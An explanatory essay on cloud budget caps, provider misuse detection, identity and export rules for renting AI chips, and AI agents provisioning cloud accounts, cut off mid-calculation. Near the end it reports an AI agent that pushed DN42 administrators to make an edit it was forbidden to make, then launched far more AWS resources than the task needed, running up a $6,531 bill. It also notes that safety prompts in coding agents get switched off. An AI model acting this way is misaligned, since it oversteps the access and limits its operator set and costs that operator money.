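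Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* explains how customers can automatically shut down a project that exceeds its budget. The customer sets up a small program that receives budget notifications and compares the cost so far with the budget. If the cost is higher, the program disconnects the project from its billing account, and Google shuts down every service in the project. Google warns that notifications arrive late and the project can still overspend, so it advises customers with limited funds to set the budget below what they can afford.

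The sample program comes in two versions, and the Python version starts in simulation mode. It writes "Billing disabled. (Simulated)" in a log and leaves everything running until the customer changes a setting. That is a sensible way to test a program that can shut down a company's systems, but a customer who forgets to change the setting has no protection. Google's setup script also gives the program administrator rights over the whole billing account, although the program only needs to switch off one project.

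Stopping a server doesn't always stop the charges. In *You Deleted Everything and AWS Is Still Charging You*, Vogel, who now promotes AWS to developers, describes getting an unexpected bill after deleting his database and servers. He explains that disks, backup copies and reserved internet addresses can remain after a server is gone, and that each costs money. Customers who have committed to buying a certain amount of computing have to keep paying until the term ends, according to AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges*. Some software subscriptions continue even after the customer closes the account.

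### Which plans have a hard limit?

The free plan that AWS offers new customers has the simplest limit. AWS closes the account when the plan ends, so the customer "literally cannot be billed", as Vogel puts it. Microsoft switches off services when a new customer's free credit runs out, unless the customer has moved to a paid plan.

Paying AWS customers had no such protection until September 2026, twenty years after EC2 opened, when AWS introduced a monthly spend limit for each project, starting at $20. Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026) reports that the rollout is gradual and covers only new customers, so the companies with the largest AWS bills can't use it yet.

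When a project reaches its limit, AWS pauses it and stops all its resources, including any servers. Nobody at AWS or at the customer has to approve this. The project's owner can raise the limit to reactivate the project, although some resources may need a manual restart. An owner who does nothing for 90 days loses the project's data permanently.

AWS promises that the customer's bill before tax will not exceed the limit. Its instructions for reactivating a paused project mention "usage that was not charged", which suggests that AWS absorbs the cost of whatever the project uses between reaching the limit and stopping. AWS adds this usage to the minimum for the new limit, so a customer who reactivates the project may have to pay for that usage. Still, AWS has a good reason to speed up its data, because it bears some of the cost of the delay.

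Owners can also choose gentler controls that begin before the limit:

| Time before AWS expects the project to reach its limit | What AWS does |
|---|---|
| About 7 days | Blocks new resources but leaves existing ones running |
| About 5 days | Pauses idle resources |
| About 4 days | Pauses the active resources that cost the most |

The first control uses a service control policy, like the rule that blocked the t2.small launch described earlier. It can cause trouble for a project that relies on auto scaling, because no new servers will start when the load rises. The second control targets forgotten servers. AWS counts an ordinary server as idle if, over the past 14 days, its processor never went above 5 percent and it sent and received less than 5 MB a day. A server caught in a programming error is usually busy, so this test would miss it.

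The third control would catch that server, but it can do damage. AWS terminates the most expensive EC2 instances after saving copies of their disks. If the main cost is capacity the customer has reserved to run its own customised AI model, AWS deletes the model too, and the customer must retrain it. These steps could also come too late in an emergency, because they are spread over a week and the Friday error would have used up a $5,000 limit in less than eight hours.

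Google made its own spend caps generally available in November 2026, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). The caps act on estimated costs at list prices, which Google can calculate faster than the real bill. But they cover only four services, two for using AI models and two for running customers' code without a server to manage. Google Cloud explains that the caps don't pause persistent resources such as computing and storage, which continue to incur charges. A customer who sets a cap will therefore still pay for a virtual machine they forget to shut down.

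Google also bills customers for anything they use before the cap takes effect. Someone with the right permission can lift the cap early, but it won't trigger again that month unless they also increase the amount. A customer who lifts it to finish one urgent job could leave the service without a limit for three weeks.

Checking the budget before the customer uses anything avoids the delay. In December 2026 AWS introduced Bedrock Gateway, which controls how much a company's staff and software spend on AI models. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that it enforces a dollar budget "before a request ever gets to the model". This works well for AI models because each request is a separate purchase. A server is harder to budget for in advance because nobody knows at launch how long it will run.

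### Why do providers prefer alerts to caps?

Providers and many of their customers worry that a hard spending limit will shut down a working business. *The Sky's the Limit* (2023), an article on whether AWS should have spending limits, put service disruption first among the drawbacks, followed by the difficulty of choosing the right amount. A successful website is especially exposed because its visitors use up its budget, as Help Net Security points out. AWS calls reaching the limit "a disruptive experience" and recommends limits mainly for learning and experiments. Providers also earn more when servers keep running, which may help explain why AWS took twenty years to offer a spending limit.

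The programmer Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that customers should have a hard cap on spending unless they tick a box to remove it. He writes that a warning email is not enough, because it may arrive at midnight while a faulty service keeps running up charges until morning. He thinks caps are more urgent now that AI coding agents make it much easier to create software that does this. He expects most businesses to prefer error messages to a surprise bill of more than $10,000.

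That last claim depends on the business. An online shop that makes $3,000 an hour would lose more than $10,000 if a cap closed it for four hours, whereas a student's test project would lose nothing. But Willison's proposal concerns the default, and it is mostly beginners and small firms who leave defaults alone. A $10,000 bill could be a disaster for them, while the shop probably employs someone who can change the setting. A company can also set a limit on the project that holds its experiments and leave its shop in a separate project without one.

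One reason to be cautious about automatic stops is that billing data can be wrong. On the evening of 16 July 2026, AWS began showing customers inflated estimates of their bills, some over a quadrillion dollars. A configuration change had broken the data that AWS uses to convert usage into charges. AWS never charged anyone these amounts, but it sent false budget alerts. A budget set to stop servers automatically could have shut down working systems. The Stack's *AWS admits bill error alarms failed to rouse engineering* (2026) reports that some estimates were too high by believable amounts. Those would have been harder for a person to dismiss.

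AWS's alarms detected the problem after eight minutes, but they neither stopped the calculation nor alerted an engineer. AWS could have stopped the calculation at any time, but its engineers learned of the problem from customers, more than four and a half hours after the alarms. The company has since changed the alarms so that they stop the calculation and alert an engineer. iTnews' *Shocked AWS customers receive astronomical bill estimates* (2026) reports that AWS temporarily stopped calculating estimates to keep the figures from climbing further. During that time, customers probably couldn't have seen a real jump in their costs either.

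### What happens when a provider suspects misuse?

Spending controls protect the customer's money but do little about a server that attacks other people's networks while staying within budget, so providers also watch for misuse. They look especially for stolen accounts, which thieves usually use to mine cryptocurrency because mining turns computing time directly into money.

Programmers sometimes accidentally post code online with a secret access key still in it. AWS looks for its customers' keys on popular code-sharing sites. When it finds one, its software attaches a policy to the key's user that denies a list of risky actions, including launching servers, and AWS notifies the customer. The denial applies whatever permissions the user had, but it doesn't stop servers that are already running, and the customer still has to cancel the key. A launch call takes only a second or two, so a thief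 who finds the key before AWS does can start servers straight away. AWS's search also can't find a key that was copied from a laptop and never published.

Providers also learn of misuse from outsiders. If a rented server attacks a website, the website's owner can report the server's internet address to the provider. The provider's staff or software typically forwards the complaint to the customer with a request for an explanation. Asking first is fairer than shutting the customer down immediately, because the complaint may be mistaken or the customer may be a victim of theft, but the server usually keeps running in the meantime.

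Providers can also suspend an account without waiting for an answer. On 19 May 2026, Google suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs other people's applications and has more than three million users. Railway's incident report, quoted in Birchtree's *Google suspended Railway's account, taking down their entire platform for hours* (2026), describes an automated action that affected many accounts and mistakenly included Railway's. TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (2026) reports that Google had detected a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, across many accounts.

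The suspension began at about 10:20 p.m. UTC, and Google lifted it nine minutes later, but Railway didn't recover fully until 6:14 a.m. A provider can therefore reverse a mistaken suspension within minutes and still leave the customer without full service for hours. Even the applications that Railway ran on other companies' clouds failed, because they depended on a part of its network hosted only at Google. Railway accepted responsibility for that weakness and promised to remove it.

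Railway says Google didn't contact customers individually beforehand, but TechRadar reported that Google had warned affected users about suspicious activity and possible lock-outs. Both accounts could be true if Google warned some customers but not Railway, or if its message went to an address that nobody at Railway was reading.

TechRadar doesn't report what Google's software detected in Railway's account. Companies like Railway are hard to judge from the outside because they rent computing from a provider and let thousands of strangers use it. One user mining cryptocurrency could make the whole account look suspicious. A person who recognised Railway's name would probably have called before cutting off a customer that spends at least $10 million a year. An automated sweep can act on thousands of accounts at once, which is useful against a wave of theft, but a mistake in its criteria can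 affect many innocent customers before anyone notices.

A provider's staff usually get involved when the customer objects. Railway complained that Google took nearly an hour to engage with it, even though the account was working again by then. Subair, an AWS customer who complained on re:Post, had been locked out for about three days. Different companies suspended the two accounts for different reasons, so the cases don't show whether big customers get faster treatment. But a provider has far more to lose by ignoring Railway, and a small firm that can't reach anyone may be unable to operate for days before a person looks at its case.

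## What does the law require providers to know about their customers?

A provider that suspends an attacker's account often doesn't know who the attacker is. The attacker can open another account with a new email address and a different card, or rent servers from a reseller that checks its customers less carefully. Investigators with a court order get only what the provider recorded at sign-up, which may be a false name and someone else's card number.

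United States law requires banks to verify their customers' identities but places no such general duty on cloud providers. Providers must still obey sanctions law, which forbids them to serve people and companies on the Treasury Department's blacklists. The Treasury can fine a provider that breaks these rules unknowingly, so providers have good reason to check customers' names against the lists. These checks can catch a blacklisted company that signs up under its own name, but they miss one that opens an account in the name of someone who isn't listed, such as an employee's relative.

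Since 2021 the US government has tried to go further. It proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers, but these apparently never took effect. In November 2026 it introduced an export rule on who may use large numbers of AI chips abroad.

### Executive Order 13984 and the 2024 proposal

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 to address foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from an American internet address and abandon the servers before investigators can catch up. He gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring US infrastructure-as-a-service providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. He also let the department restrict or ban accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers in countries where hackers made heavy use of American cloud services.

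The Commerce Department took three years to publish its proposed rule, which came out on 29 January 2024. By then, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, and told the department to cover the training of large AI models as well.

Under the proposal, each provider would have written a customer identification programme much like a bank's. For every foreign customer it would have collected:

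- a name and address
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer used the account, with dates and times.

If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning the people who owned at least 25 percent of it or exercised substantial control over it. If three people owned 60, 30 and 10 percent of a software firm in Singapore, the provider would have had to identify the first two, and the third only if that person exercised substantial control.

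AWS already asks new customers for most of the basic details. The larger change would have been the requirement to verify them, either with documents such as a passport or by checking them against a reliable database. Each provider could have chosen its methods according to the risk, but would have had to decide in advance when to refuse an account it couldn't verify. It would also have had to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account, and certify its programme to Commerce every year.

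Americans were exempt, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking, so it would have had to ask every customer. It would also have had to make sure that foreign resellers of its services ran similar programmes.

Commerce offered to let providers with a good programme for detecting and deterring abuse apply for an exemption from the identity checks. This was reasonable, because a hacker with a convincing forged passport passes an identity check, but what his servers do may still expose him. But monitoring behaviour also produces mistakes, such as when Google's software wrongly suspended Railway's account.

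### Reports on large training runs

The part of the proposal that came from Biden's order covered what customers did with the machines. It would have required providers to tell Commerce within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer's purchase could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The report would have named the customer, estimated the number of calculations, given the expected start and end dates, and described how the customer protected the finished model from theft.

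Commerce was to define "large" later. Until then, Biden's order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, performed on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, the work takes

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

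At a hypothetical $4 per chip-hour, that costs about $278 million. It is about 400 times the largest Capacity Block that AWS sold through its website in 2023. A customer buying that much would almost certainly have negotiated a contract, so the provider would already have known its name. The government would mainly have learned from the report that the training was happening.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect these reports and the threshold. Executive Order 13984 remained in force, so Commerce could still finish the rules on identity, but it appears never to have done so. Because a proposed rule is not binding, an American provider can still open an account for a foreign customer who has a working payment card and answers a phone call.

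China's law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, requires companies that sell cloud services to obtain customers' real identity information and refuse anyone who won't give it. The duty applies when the customer signs up or the provider agrees to supply the service. It covers orders of any size, from a student's web server to a cluster of GPUs.

### Should identity checks start at a computing threshold?

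Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed checking only the largest users. "Know your customer", or KYC, is the banking term for establishing who a customer is and, in stricter versions, who owns or controls them. They wanted the US government to set a threshold of computing power high enough to exempt most developers. Providers would verify customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

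They saw an advantage in controlling chip rentals rather than chip sales. A government can't easily recover a chip once it has left the country, but a provider can switch off rented chips at any time. A provider can also limit how many chips a customer rents, for example by allowing fifty but refusing five thousand.

Checking customers costs money, and small providers can least afford it. The threshold largely addresses this objection by limiting checks to the largest customers. If a provider gains a million customers a year, a basic $20 check on each would cost $20 million, whereas a much more careful $2,000 check on the 1,000 largest would cost $2 million. Firms that sell thousands of GPUs on long contracts already study their customers' finances, so they would be adding questions to an existing investigation.

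Privacy is a harder problem, because customers keep trade secrets and medical records on rented servers and don't want the provider looking through them. Supporters of KYC can reply that providers already count chips and hours for billing, so they can tell when a customer passes a threshold without seeing its data. But without seeing the data, a provider can't confirm what the customer is doing. People with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as dissidents, seldom need hundreds of GPUs, so a threshold protects them better than Commerce's 2024 proposal would have.

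American rules might also drive customers to providers abroad. Egan and Heim proposed persuading other governments to adopt matching rules. This would take years, and a country that wanted to attract data centres could profit by refusing. It is quicker to put conditions on the chips themselves, most of which depend on American technology wherever they end up. BIS took that approach in November 2026.

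Resellers create a gap because the provider knows the reseller but not the reseller's customers. Railway, which has millions of users, is a legitimate example. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making providers responsible for their resellers' checks. That would have helped with large, reputable resellers. Providers would have had more trouble judging the paperwork of a small reseller, which would lose business by being strict.

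A customer could also divide the work so that no single account crosses the threshold. If the accounts are with one provider, shared owners or payment details can reveal the connection. Splitting a single huge training run between providers is harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly over very fast links, and placing them at distant sites slows the training. Distance is much less of an obstacle to running a finished model or trying out many small ones, since those jobs divide easily, and no provider can see what a customer rents elsewhere. A fixed threshold also catches less over time as training methods improve, so Egan and Heim wanted one that the government would keep adjusting.

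### Is renting out a chip an export?

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the restrictions from 17 November 2023. A Chinese company can't avoid them by taking delivery in another country or buying through a foreign subsidiary. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the restrictions depend on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

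But the company could rent the same chips from a data centre in Malaysia. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the user.

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would extend the government's export powers to the use of controlled technology through the cloud. It would let the Commerce Department write rules, but wouldn't itself require any provider to check a customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reported on 18 November that the bill had not become law. If it still hasn't when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will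 expire and have to be reintroduced.

Three days after the House vote, a government rule allowed licences for some chip sales to China if, among other conditions, the recipient used "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese data centre that bought chips under such a licence therefore had to check its cloud customers, while an American data centre with the same chips had no comparable duty.

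BIS then released a rule on remote access without waiting for Congress. It gives the publication date as 19 November 2026. According to its press release (BIS 2026), the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

It is uncertain whether BIS had the power to do this. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS regulates what happens to the chip and avoids calling the rental an export. If a data centre abroad starts using its chips for a restricted customer, BIS treats the new use as a "transfer" that needs permission. The duties on companies that ship chips are probably easier to defend legally, because BIS has long controlled exports according to how the buyer will use them. An operator that bought its chips legally two years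 ago and has shipped nothing since has a better argument that it is only selling a service.

### Who needs a licence under the November 2026 rule?

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, knowing that they will go to a data centre that gives restricted companies more than a set amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. TechCrunch counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

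Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Japan, which has agreed to rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. If the server maker knows about the agreement, it needs a licence before it ships. If instead the data centre has only Japanese customers when the chips arrive and signs up the subsidiary a year later, the server maker did nothing wrong, but the data centre needs a licence before it gives the subsidiary access. WilmerHale found no exception for US operators, so an American company running the data centre would need a licence too.

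Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue serving them without one "face future export restrictions", so they may be unable to buy more chips. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't say which prohibition the licence would exempt them from.

BIS also claims that an older rule already required a licence if a restricted company would use more than half of a data centre's computing power. Nvidia reportedly applied a similar test to its own buyers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

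The rule appears to leave out data centres in the United States, since a chip that stays in Virginia hasn't been exported. A Chinese company that wants to rent 1,000 H100s might face fewer legal obstacles in Virginia than in Japan. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify that customer, but it wouldn't have stopped the rental.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers these five countries likely places for smuggling. It exempts recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, provided the supplier sends BIS monthly reports naming the parties and their parents. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, with its own exception.

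### What does a supplier have to know?

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use at the time of the transaction. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that, in export law, awareness of a high probability of that use counts as knowledge. A supplier that deliberately avoids asking can't rely on its ignorance.

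According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS also expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of the data centre's own KYC checks, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If a supplier delivers chips without a licence, it must warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one.

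This question about ownership is broader than the test for a licence. If a Chinese shareholder owns 20 percent of a German AI company, the data centre may have to mention it. But the company is headquartered in Germany and has no parent in China, so no licence would be needed on most law firms' reading.

A chip maker may sell to a server maker, which sells to a data centre, which rents to a neocloud, which rents to an AI developer, which trains a model for another company. The rule covers access through intermediaries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that it also covers a permitted customer that uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company. The chip maker is therefore supposed to consider a contract four or five steps down the chain, between companies it may not know.

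Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing long-term contracts may not entitle suppliers and operators to this information. A neocloud might have promised its customers confidentiality, or might suspect that a supplier would use the information to approach them directly, but the rule still gives the neocloud a strong reason to answer.

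Lawyers disagree slightly about what happens if a data centre refuses to answer. National Law Review describes the refusal as a "red flag" that the supplier must resolve before proceeding. Katten says the supplier is then presumed to know of a prohibited use. Under the first reading, a supplier could perhaps resolve its doubts by checking company registers and other public records, though few would want to rely on that for a shipment worth $50 million.

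One exception depends on the customer's purpose. No licence is necessary if the data centre provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that picks products for an online shop or videos for a social network. According to WilmerHale, the software must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things, so a system that also writes product descriptions wouldn't qualify. The arrangement must be reported to BIS. Checking that a customer keeps to it would be difficult, because the same GPUs can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day.

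### How much is 12 million TPP?

The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. BIS uses TPP to compare chips that work with numbers of different lengths. To calculate it, one takes the most operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, and multiplies by the length of each number in bits. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

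1,979 × 8 = 15,832

and the threshold corresponds to 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832, or about 758 chips. TechCrunch's estimate, as given by The Vanguard USA, was about 750. The newer B200 does about 4,500 trillion such operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000.

| Equipment | TPP | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 15,832 | about 758 |
| Server with eight H100s | 126,656 | 95 |
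| One B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Server with eight B200s | 288,000 | 42 |

A single eight-GPU H100 server therefore uses about 1 percent of the allowance. AWS's largest Capacity Block in 2023, with 512 H100s, would have used about two thirds. At $4 per chip-hour, renting 758 H100s costs about $3,000 an hour, or $2.2 million for a 30-day month. A medium-sized AI company could easily afford this, but a hobbyist could not.

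WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The Biden administration issued worldwide chip controls, called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced them. They would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The threshold is also much lower than the one in Biden's order on AI, which was 10²⁶ operations. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform that many.

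TPP measures computing speed, regardless of how long the chips are used. Read literally, the threshold covers a restricted company that rents 800 H100s for a day, or 19,200 chip-hours. It does not cover one that rents 700 for a year, even though that company uses 6.1 million chip-hours, over 300 times as much.

It is also unclear whether different customers' chips count together. WilmerHale describes the limit in terms of the access that restricted "companies" receive at a data centre, while Katten describes it as applying to "a" restricted company. Suppose two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H100s from the same data centre. Each firm's chips total about 6.3 million TPP, which is too little to require a licence, but the operator would need one if the two were counted together, at 12.7 million. If customers are counted together, a firm that rents GPUs by the hour could cross the threshold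 with 95 small Chinese customers, each using one eight-GPU server. It would then have to check the headquarters of customers far too small to matter individually. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could clarify this.

BIS requires operators to count "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A neocloud therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's cluster between two connected buildings. But a restricted company that rents 400 H100s from each of two unconnected firms would apparently stay under the threshold at both, and neither firm would necessarily learn about the other rental.

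### Does any of these rules require a person to approve a launch?

The rules differ in what somebody has to find out, and only one of them gives a government official a decision about computing capacity.

| Rule | In force? | What somebody has to find out | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sanctions | Yes | Identity: is the customer on a blacklist? | Provider's staff or software |
| China's fraud law | Yes | Identity: who is the customer? | Provider's staff or software |
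| US proposal of January 2024 | No | Identity and owners, plus purpose for very large training runs | Provider's staff or software |
| Remote Access Security Act | No | Nothing until Commerce writes rules under it | – |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | Yes | Nationality: where do the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters? Purpose matters for the recommender exception | BIS officials, if the case needs a licence |

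None of these rules requires approval for each instance. Even the 2024 proposal would have let software check a passport against a database and open the account, after which the customer could have launched servers as before. BIS officials review licence applications case by case and can refuse them, but they are approving a supply of chips or an arrangement between a data centre and a customer. While the licence is in force, the customer's programs can start and stop machines without BIS being told of each launch.

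A data centre could enforce the threshold the way AWS enforces a quota. Once staff have marked an account as belonging to a restricted company, software can refuse any launch that would take such accounts past 12 million TPP. But if a Chinese company rents through a Singapore firm that hides its owner, and staff believe the firm's paperwork, the account won't be marked and the software will allow every launch.

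## What can an AI agent provision through its user's account?

An AI agent can provision whatever its user's credentials allow. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent, which uses an AI model to write and run software, to test how a website copes with heavy traffic. The model writes a command that starts ten servers, and the agent runs it in the engineer's terminal. Amazon's command-line tool signs the request with the engineer's key, and AWS handles it like any other launch.

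When an AI agent uses an engineer's key to launch servers, AWS logs the launch under the engineer's name. TechTarget's *AWS launches FinOps agent, expands Bedrock cost tracking* (2026) describes how AWS uses CloudTrail, its log of API calls, to trace a rise in costs to the user or role that caused it. A company can give each agent its own role, but AWS can then tell that an agent launched the servers only from the company's label for that role. The identity checks that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 wouldn't have changed this either, because they concerned the customer and not the program making the call.

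Scripts and auto scaling software have for years launched servers without a person starting each one. But the person who writes a script sets the type of server and the maximum number, and a colleague can read both in the file. An agent can choose both while it works, even if its instructions mention neither. A company that lets an agent use its account has therefore given it standing permission to make purchases that nobody has specified yet.

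### Confirmation prompts

Most coding agents can show the user a command and wait for an answer before running it. The user can typically allow the command once, refuse it, or allow similar commands from then on. If the user reads each command and answers each time, this comes close to per-instance approval.

It works only if the user can tell what the command will do. These two could start the same five servers:

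```
aws ec2 run-instances --instance-type m8g.12xlarge --count 5 ...
aws cloudformation deploy --template-file scan.yaml --stack-name scan
```

A command that launches servers directly shows their type and number, but not their price. A command that deploys a CloudFormation template shows only the template's file name. To find out what the template will create, the user has to open the file or ask for a change set, and someone using an agent to avoid learning CloudFormation probably won't do either.

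Users also get tired of answering approval prompts. An agent may run dozens of commands in an hour, nearly all of them harmless, such as listing files or running a test. Allowing "similar commands" removes many of the prompts, but the resulting rule can be too broad. A user who allows every command that begins with "aws" so that the agent can list the company's servers has also allowed it to launch new ones.

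Users can also turn the prompts off. Anthropic's Claude Code has an option called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and OpenAI's Codex has one with a similar warning in its name. People use these options despite the warnings because an agent working overnight would otherwise have to wait until morning for approval. The agent can also skip Terraform's own confirmation prompt.

A permission is more reliable than a prompt because AWS enforces it, even if the user has turned off every prompt on the laptop.

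AWS has been fairly cautious with its own agents. Its DevOps Agent reads logs and firewall rules to find out why a firewall is blocking traffic, then presents a plan for a person to review, according to Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026). TechTarget reports that the FinOps Agent, which investigates cloud costs, makes recommendations but doesn't yet carry them out. Both agents can be useful without changing a running system, but a coding agent that has to put a website online can't.

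### How does an agent open a new account?

An agent used to need its user's help to open an account with a provider. On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare, which hosts websites and applications on a worldwide network, announced a protocol it had designed with the payments company Stripe to remove most of the user's work (Cloudflare, 2026). Users access the protocol through Stripe Projects, an addition to Stripe's command-line tool.

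Suppose a baker who has never used Cloudflare wants a website. She installs the tool, signs in to Stripe, starts a project, and asks her agent to build the site and put it on a new domain. The agent uses three kinds of information from Stripe and Cloudflare to do this.

The agent first runs `stripe projects catalog`, which returns a machine-readable list of available services, using data that each provider supplies. It then chooses from the list according to the baker's instructions and preferences, so she doesn't need to know that Cloudflare sells domains.

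Next, the agent runs `stripe projects add cloudflare/registrar:domain`, and Stripe confirms the baker's identity to Cloudflare. If no Cloudflare account uses her email address, Cloudflare automatically creates one. It then returns an API token, a credential for later calls, which Stripe's tool stores for the agent to use. If she already had an account, Cloudflare would first ask her to grant access to it. This extra approval makes sense because an agent could damage what is already in an existing account, while a new one is empty.

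When the agent buys the domain, Stripe adds a payment token to the request. Cloudflare can use this token to bill the baker, and the agent never receives her card number. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. After buying the domain, the agent uses the API token to publish the site.

The baker still has to sign in to Stripe, add a payment method if Stripe doesn't have one, and accept Cloudflare's terms of service. She doesn't have to choose a provider, fill in a sign-up form, copy a token from a web page or type her card number into Cloudflare's site.

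### How much does the provider learn about the user?

Cloudflare relies on Stripe to identify the user, and its announcement doesn't explain how Stripe does this. Stripe has to check businesses that accept payments through it, much as a bank would. But someone who signs in only to buy services may have given little more than an email address and a card. Cloudflare would then know about as much about that person as AWS does after an ordinary sign-up.

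Stripe is only the first such partner. Cloudflare says any platform whose users sign in can fill the same role. A company that sells a coding agent could open Cloudflare accounts for its users with one API call each, and Cloudflare would rely on whatever checks that company had made, as providers do with resellers. Cloudflare's staff don't approve each account, but they probably approve each platform, since Cloudflare asks interested platforms to email it.

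### Is the $100 limit enough?

The default limit of $100 a month is low enough to prevent a disastrous bill from one provider, but it applies to each provider separately. One of Stripe's ready-made projects, for a subscription business, combines eight providers. An agent that reached the default limit with all eight would spend $800 in a month, which could hurt a small business such as a bakery.

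It is also unclear how the limit works for services that charge by usage. Stripe can refuse a $150 subscription because the price is known in advance, but the cost of a busy website isn't known until visitors have arrived. Cloudflare doesn't explain whether it would switch the site off at $100 or cover the excess itself. For users who want to raise the limit, it suggests budget alerts, which only send a warning.

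Stripe Projects was in open beta when Cloudflare announced the protocol. By September 2026, Stripe was advertising hosting, databases, sign-in systems and AI models from many providers. Some of these providers rent out machines fairly directly. Fly runs customers' applications on virtual machines, and E2B provides isolated environments in which agents can run code. Customers enter their billing details once, pay each provider its standard rates, and can upgrade their plans from the command line. Stripe doesn't mention a spending limit in its description of the product, so users should check whether the $100 default still applies before relying on it.

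### The DN42 bill

An agent with an ordinary AWS key had no such limit in May 2026, and it ran up a bill of $6,531.30 in about a day. Lan Tian (2026) tells the story in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, a blog post filed under "Fun". DN42 is a hobbyist network for practising the technology behind the internet's main connections. Most of its members use small, cheap virtual servers.

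On 9 May a user called JertLinc3522 wrote to DN42's administrators, claiming to be a "friendly AI agent" whose user wanted an index of the network. The agent said its instructions prevented it from writing code in git repositories, the shared folders where DN42 keeps its register of members. It asked the administrators to register it instead, and said it had a deadline because its AWS key would expire the following week. They told it to read the registration guide and closed the request.

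An AI agent that was forbidden to edit text files had full access to AWS, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), which draws on Lan Tian's account. The agent chose five m8g.12xlarge servers, along with load balancers, which share traffic between servers, and functions on Lambda, AWS's service for running short pieces of code. It wanted to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case something failed. It then applied its CloudFormation template several times, creating another copy of the system each time.

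The operator found out when AWS charged their card. AWS later agreed to reduce the bill to $1,894. People who discussed the case estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the work.

Five servers can't explain the bill. Each m8g.12xlarge has 48 vCPUs and 192 GiB of memory, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 M8g Instances*. Vantage's *m8gn.12xlarge* gives a price of $3.492 an hour for a closely related server with the same processors and memory but a much faster network connection. The type the agent used was probably cheaper, so this price gives a generous estimate:

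5 servers × $3.492 × 24 hours = $419

That is about 6 percent of the bill. The agent would have needed about 78 servers, more than fifteen times its original five, to spend $6,531 in a day on servers alone.

The duplicate copies must account for some of the difference, and the load balancers and Lambda functions for some more. Data traffic may have mattered as well, because AWS charges for data that leaves its network. At a hypothetical 9 cents a gigabyte, sending data at the 20 gigabits per second the agent was aiming for would cost

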